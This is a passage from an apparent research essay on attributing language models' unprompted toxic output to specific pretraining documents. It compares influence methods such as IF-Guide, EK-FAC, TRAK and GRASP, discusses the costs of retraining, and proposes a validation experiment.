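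It makes more sense to ask which documents raise the rate at which a model writes toxic text. Let r be the probability that a sample from the start token is toxic, which is the sum of p(x) over all toxic texts x. Differentiating gives

∇log r = average of ∇log p(x) over toxic samples

Researchers could draw many samples at temperature 1, keep the toxic ones, average their loss gradients, and use the result in place of ∇L(q) in the influence formula. They could also subtract the average gradient for non-toxic samples, as IF-Guide does. The average of ∇log p(x) over all samples is zero, so with enough samples this subtraction changes only the scale of the result. With fewer samples, it should help cancel noise from common words.

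Coalson and colleagues first tried using their model's own completions, but too few were toxic and those were too similar, so they used RealToxicityPrompts instead. Those texts represent toxic continuations of selected prompts, not what a model writes from the start token. IF-Guide needed about 5,000 toxic texts to work well. At GPT-2's unprompted toxicity rate of 1.6%, collecting that many would take about 310,000 samples, and the classifier would have wrongly flagged some of the texts collected.

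The bigger problem is that the cause may be spread over very many documents. If one document in a thousand is abusive, a corpus of 3 billion documents contains 3 million abusive ones. By the mixture argument, removing any one of them would lower the rate of abusive samples by about one part in 3 million. A correct attribution would then be a very long list of documents, with scores so small that they would be easy to confuse with noise.

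*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how repetition affects attribution by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. When one document taught each fact, the attribution method EK-FAC found that document 70% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found only 45% of them. The score of another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

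Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in each document state the fact, so averaging over the whole document dilutes their signal. The usual loss weakens it further by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of its gradient. When they removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, a simple gradient method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them in one test. This may not work as well for a general tendency to write abuse, which may lack the few distinctive tokens that identify an invented fact.

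Adding up many small scores isn't reliable either. If two documents are near-copies, the second teaches the model little that it didn't learn from the first. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, therefore subtract a penalty for overlap from the total:

value of a group = Σ aᵢ − λ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is the score of document i on its own, uᵢ is the direction in which it moves the model's parameters, and λ is a constant chosen by testing. Compared with a single document, two identical copies double the first term but quadruple the second.

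To test this, they trained 50-million-parameter models on different subsets of a pool of 10 billion pretraining tokens and compared each method's predictions with the models' losses on benchmark questions. The average rank correlation was 0.36 for GRASP, 0.17 for TracIn (which uses gradient similarity) and 0.05 for BM25. GRASP did best, but its predictions were still rough. A rare behaviour such as unprompted abuse would probably be harder to predict than a benchmark loss.

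### Retraining without the documents

The most direct way to check an attribution is to remove the documents thought to cause the behaviour, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. This would not work for one document at a time, because the effect would be far smaller than the chance differences between two training runs. Researchers usually test groups of documents, as Min and colleagues did.

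According to Jiao and colleagues, scoring a method this way requires retraining hundreds of models. By the earlier cost estimates, training 300 models the size of those in the 4chan experiment would cost about $100,000, and training 300 like those Tice and colleagues trained would cost over $10 million.

Researchers sometimes use checks that take less compute than retraining, but these measure different things. Matlin and colleagues point out that deleting a document, giving it more weight and changing the whole mixture are separate interventions, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to another. They also consider unlearning (training a finished model to forget something) a poor substitute for retraining, because the behaviour can return and the model can lose related knowledge. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language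 models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or removing the data.

A failed check can be hard to interpret. When Coalson and colleagues removed the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores, toxicity hardly changed. The scores may have been wrong, or the model may have learned much the same thing from the remaining documents. Even a successful check needs to be compared with removing other forum posts, since removing any large set of them might make a model less abusive.

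A fairly small experiment could test attribution on unprompted output. Researchers could train models on a full corpus and on three reduced versions: one without the documents identified by attribution, one without the same number flagged by a toxicity classifier, and one without the same number chosen at random. Training three models on each of the four versions would cost about $4,000 in total at the scale of the 4chan experiment. Computing influence scores for 20 billion tokens with a small model would add roughly $260. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the toxic rate from 1.6% to 1.4% between two models, researchers would need about 58,000 samples from the start token of each. If the models trained without the attributed documents wrote less toxic text than those trained without the flagged ones, attribution would have found causes that the classifier missed.
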